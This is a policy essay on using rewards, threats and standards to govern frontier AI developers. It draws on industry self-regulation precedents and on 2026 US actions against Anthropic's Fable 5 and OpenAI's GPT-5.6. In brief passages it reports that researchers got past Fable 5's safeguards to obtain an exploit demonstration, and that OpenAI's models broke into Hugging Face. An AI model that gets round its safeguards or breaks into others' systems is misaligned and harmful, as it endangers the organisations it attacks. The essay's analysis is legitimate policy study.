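Evidence from industry is more useful because companies had real money at stake. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the American chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care program in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. The idea grew out of the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the program had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

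King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production.

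The comparison shows that even a sophisticated program can fail to separate careful companies from careless ones. It does not prove that the program made its members worse, because companies that join such a program differ from those that stay out, and a company with a bad reputation has more reason to want the label. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, studied Responsible Care in Australia and also found that collective action problems weakened it.

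The industry later changed the program, and by 2002 it was defending itself by pointing to a new management system and to a mandatory security program with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* concludes from King's research that effective programs generally discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

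Xepapadeas counts a program from the same industry, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 program, among the successes. The EPA asked companies to voluntarily cut their discharges of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals, under a background threat of legislation. The EPA also set a specific target that outsiders could check, so the threat was not the only difference between the two programs.

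In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) complicate the case for threats. They studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined an EPA program that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. This reward would be worthless if the EPA never penalized anybody.

Factories that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Factories with poor compliance records were also much less likely to keep the promise.

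A manager who signs up to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspections continue. The factories that volunteered without a threat may also have been better run already. Either way, the study supports general, continuing pressure over threats to individual companies. Its finding about poor compliers is strong evidence against relying on self-regulation for the least careful developer, with or without a reward.

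### The nuclear industry's safety club

Arbel and other admirers of self-regulation point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect plants and grades each plant's performance. It does not publish the grades, but it discusses them with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their colleagues are letting the others down.

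The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book on this history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. Federal law strengthens this shared interest by making every reactor owner help pay if an accident causes damage beyond the plant's own insurance. INPO's grades also affect what companies pay to an insurer the industry owns jointly, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even if nothing goes wrong.

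INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor and can shut one down. Rees describes how INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board of directors much harder, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure had a large effect, but only after the commission had used its power.

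INPO's example therefore supports creating industry bodies, but not relying on incentives alone. AI companies lack the conditions INPO worked under. No American agency licenses frontier models, no law makes Google pay for damage that OpenAI causes, and no insurer sets the whole industry's premiums. Electricity companies in the 1980s could also share safety methods without losing customers to each other because they mostly served separate territories, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers.

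INPO's secret grades are also a poor model for AI. Secrecy may make plant managers franker with inspectors, and it may do the same for AI labs that hire auditors under the Joint Commitment. But the nuclear commission has its own inspectors and does not depend on INPO for information. If AI auditors reported only to the companies they audited, nobody outside could act on a bad report.

### The United States in the summer of 2026

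On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Trump also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. He added that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

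The order offered developers little in return beyond the government's help and goodwill. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, wrote three days later that the order provided a useful structure for regulation but failed to make the framework mandatory.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending against cyberattacks. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

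Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

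Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to share information about misuse quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

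*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the government used its legal power to get what it had asked for after the company declined.

OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against hackers. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer and about 20 partners had access at launch, which was stricter than the company had expected. The administration cleared a broad release within two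 weeks.

### Is this still an incentives-only policy?

Developers could formally refuse to join the framework without penalty, but the export controls were binding on Anthropic. From 12 June, any developer thinking of refusing a White House request also had to consider what had happened to Anthropic.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls implicitly threaten every future frontier model. Conner writes that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one. He repeated the description in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, which covers national security law. The view extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto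 involuntary licensing regime.

OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence of a threat than it first appears. The company describes its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source saying OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it might have accepted some limits anyway. But a staggered release OpenAI had planned for is different from one in which officials approve the customers, and Anthropic's example can only have made it harder for OpenAI to object.

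A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same article, two people familiar with the matter said that the government was deciding which companies could use the latest models.

Whatever one calls the arrangement, it no longer tests what rewards can do alone. If developers now give the government early access to their models, they may be acting out of goodwill, hope for smoother releases or fear of export controls. The threat may also have reduced what the government has to pay. Suppose a developer expects early access to cost it $200 million in delayed sales, and believes that refusing would bring a 30 percent chance of a shutdown costing $1 billion. Its expected loss from refusing is $300 million, so it would cooperate without payment.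 Without the threat, the government would have to offer at least $200 million.

### An unwritten threat or a written rule

The government finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials had met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the framework would cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

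An unwritten threat has some advantages. The government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, even though Congress had not passed any law on frontier models. Officials can also respond to dangers that nobody wrote down in advance, whereas California's lawmakers had to define a reportable incident beforehand, and their definition left out the Hugging Face break-in. A company that does not know exactly what would prompt the government to act may also be more cautious.

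A threat encourages safety only if safe companies are less likely to suffer from it. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion. If a careless developer has a 30 percent chance of a shutdown and a careful one has a 20 percent chance, being careful reduces the expected loss by $100 million. The remaining $200 million of expected loss falls on the developer whether or not it is careful. If a clear rule cut the careful developer's chance to 2 percent, being careful would reduce the expected loss by $280 million with the same penalty.

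Anthropic's case suggests that the gap may be small. By its own account, it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. It still lost both models over a technique that, it says, drew out only capabilities other companies' models also had. Anthropic has an interest in presenting events this way, and the government has not published its evidence. But a competitor that believes Anthropic's account would conclude that better safeguards offer little protection from a shutdown.

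A competitor might conclude that good relations with the White House, rather than safety work, protect it from a shutdown. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, warned against a system that can target "politically unfavored actors". If the chance of a shutdown depends on politics, companies will spend money on lobbying that they could have spent on safety. Conner adds that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of its release.

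Outsiders also cannot tell whether the officials have the expertise to make these decisions. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained of an "almost vibes-based system". Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

Several groups have tried to get the framework published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump on 9 September. They accept that parts of the framework may need to stay secret but argue that the standards and procedures should not, partly because sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage.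 The signatories range from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

A written rule would also have a firmer legal basis. An analysis in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked it. Export controls rest on separate powers and can keep a model from foreign users, but they don't govern how a lab tests it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks after the government had shown how forcefully it could act on a release.

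Even Anthropic wants the government to keep the power. Both of its statements ask for rules in law, and the first says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law could let the government act as quickly as it did in June while requiring it to explain its action to a judge soon afterward.

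### Three ways to combine rewards and penalties

The simplest combination is a legal minimum with rewards for exceeding it. The EPA's Performance Track program let companies that went beyond their legal duties report less often and get more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). These rewards cost the government little, but they were possible only because the law already required reports and permits.

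An AI law could borrow faster reviews as a reward. If it required 30 days of government testing before each release, a developer with an excellent record might get a decision in 10. Saving those 20 days could be worth more to a frontier developer than any tax credit Congress is likely to pass. Less frequent reporting would be a bad reward, because regulators already know too little about what happens inside AI labs. The law's minimum requirements would have to include every protection the public needs, since a developer can ignore the rewards for doing more.

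The second design is a mandate that takes effect only if companies miss a voluntary target. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, apply it to pollution from many scattered sources, such as farms around a lake. The government sets a goal for the lake and announces a tax that will apply if the farmers miss it. If the policy is designed well, the threat alone makes them meet the goal at the lowest possible cost, and the government never has to collect the tax.

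Writing the trigger into law in advance answers much of the worry that promises will forestall legislation. Companies can escape the mandate only by meeting the target, and the threat does not fade when Congress turns to something else. But nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, as a regulator can measure the pollution in a lake, and waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose. The trigger would have to depend on what companies do, such as whether they publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities before each release. Congress could attach such a trigger to the deadlines in the Joint Commitment. To discourage free riding, the mandate should apply at once to any developer that misses the target, even if the others have met it.

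Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the third design, escalating penalties, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their pyramid of enforcement, the regulator starts with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. The regulator can be friendly at the bottom because companies know it can take away their licenses.

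In June 2026, the government seems to have skipped the middle of the enforcement pyramid. It reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then imposed a measure that took the model away from everyone, and relented after the company improved its safeguards with a filter. Intermediate steps, such as a formal warning and a deadline for fixing the flaw, might have produced the same filter without the shutdown.

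Escalation works best on repeated, moderate offenses. It is dangerous where the first violation could be a catastrophe, so for some rules the regulator would have to start with penalties close to the most severe. The highest penalty must also be believable, and a company might doubt that a government would shut down a model that hospitals, banks and the military depend on. The export controls reduced that doubt, because the government used them to remove a leading model for nearly three weeks.

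| Design | What happens to a developer that refuses | What the government must be able to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum with rewards above it | It must still meet the minimum | Whether it meets the minimum, and who deserves a reward | A minimum set too low leaves serious dangers to voluntary action |
| Mandate if voluntary targets are missed | Nothing at first, then the mandate | Whether it has met the target | The public has no legal protection before the trigger |
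| Escalating penalties | Persuasion, then increasingly severe penalties | Each breach, and whether the company has corrected it | The first breach may already be a catastrophe |

Only the first design protects the public from the start against a developer with no interest in rewards. The other two are better seen as ways to extend or enforce a minimum. A law could immediately require tests for the worst known dangers, enforce that requirement with escalating penalties, and use a trigger for newer practices that companies are still trying out.

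### Standards and evidence come first

Rewards and penalties both need a definition of acceptable conduct and a way of checking it. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that governing frontier AI takes standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating specific standards. But people who prefer rewards can accept the rest of the proposal, because the standards and evidence can be combined with either kind of incentive.

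The two sides can work together on tests while they disagree about policy, since credits and fines can rely on the same ones. Brundage also lists private sources of pressure that could use the same standards, including insurers, investors and corporate customers. An insurer might charge less to a developer that went beyond the legal minimum, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants with good grades.

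The choice of incentive affects how easy it is to get the evidence, however. A company has a reason to show its best work to win a reward and to hide its worst to avoid a fine. Brundage would therefore encourage companies to report their mistakes honestly, which in practice could mean smaller fines for those that come forward. This is close to the EPA program that Short and Toffel studied, where companies followed through best when they knew inspectors were likely to visit.

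Brundage also suggests that governments could pay whistleblowers, as financial regulators do. The purpose of this reward would be to make a penalty credible. If the fine for skipping a required test is $500 million and a lab has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the fine deters the lab only when skipping the test would save less than $25 million. If a bounty for employees raised the chance to 20 percent, the same fine would deter the lab when skipping the test would save less than $100 million, and the government could pay the bounty out of the fine.
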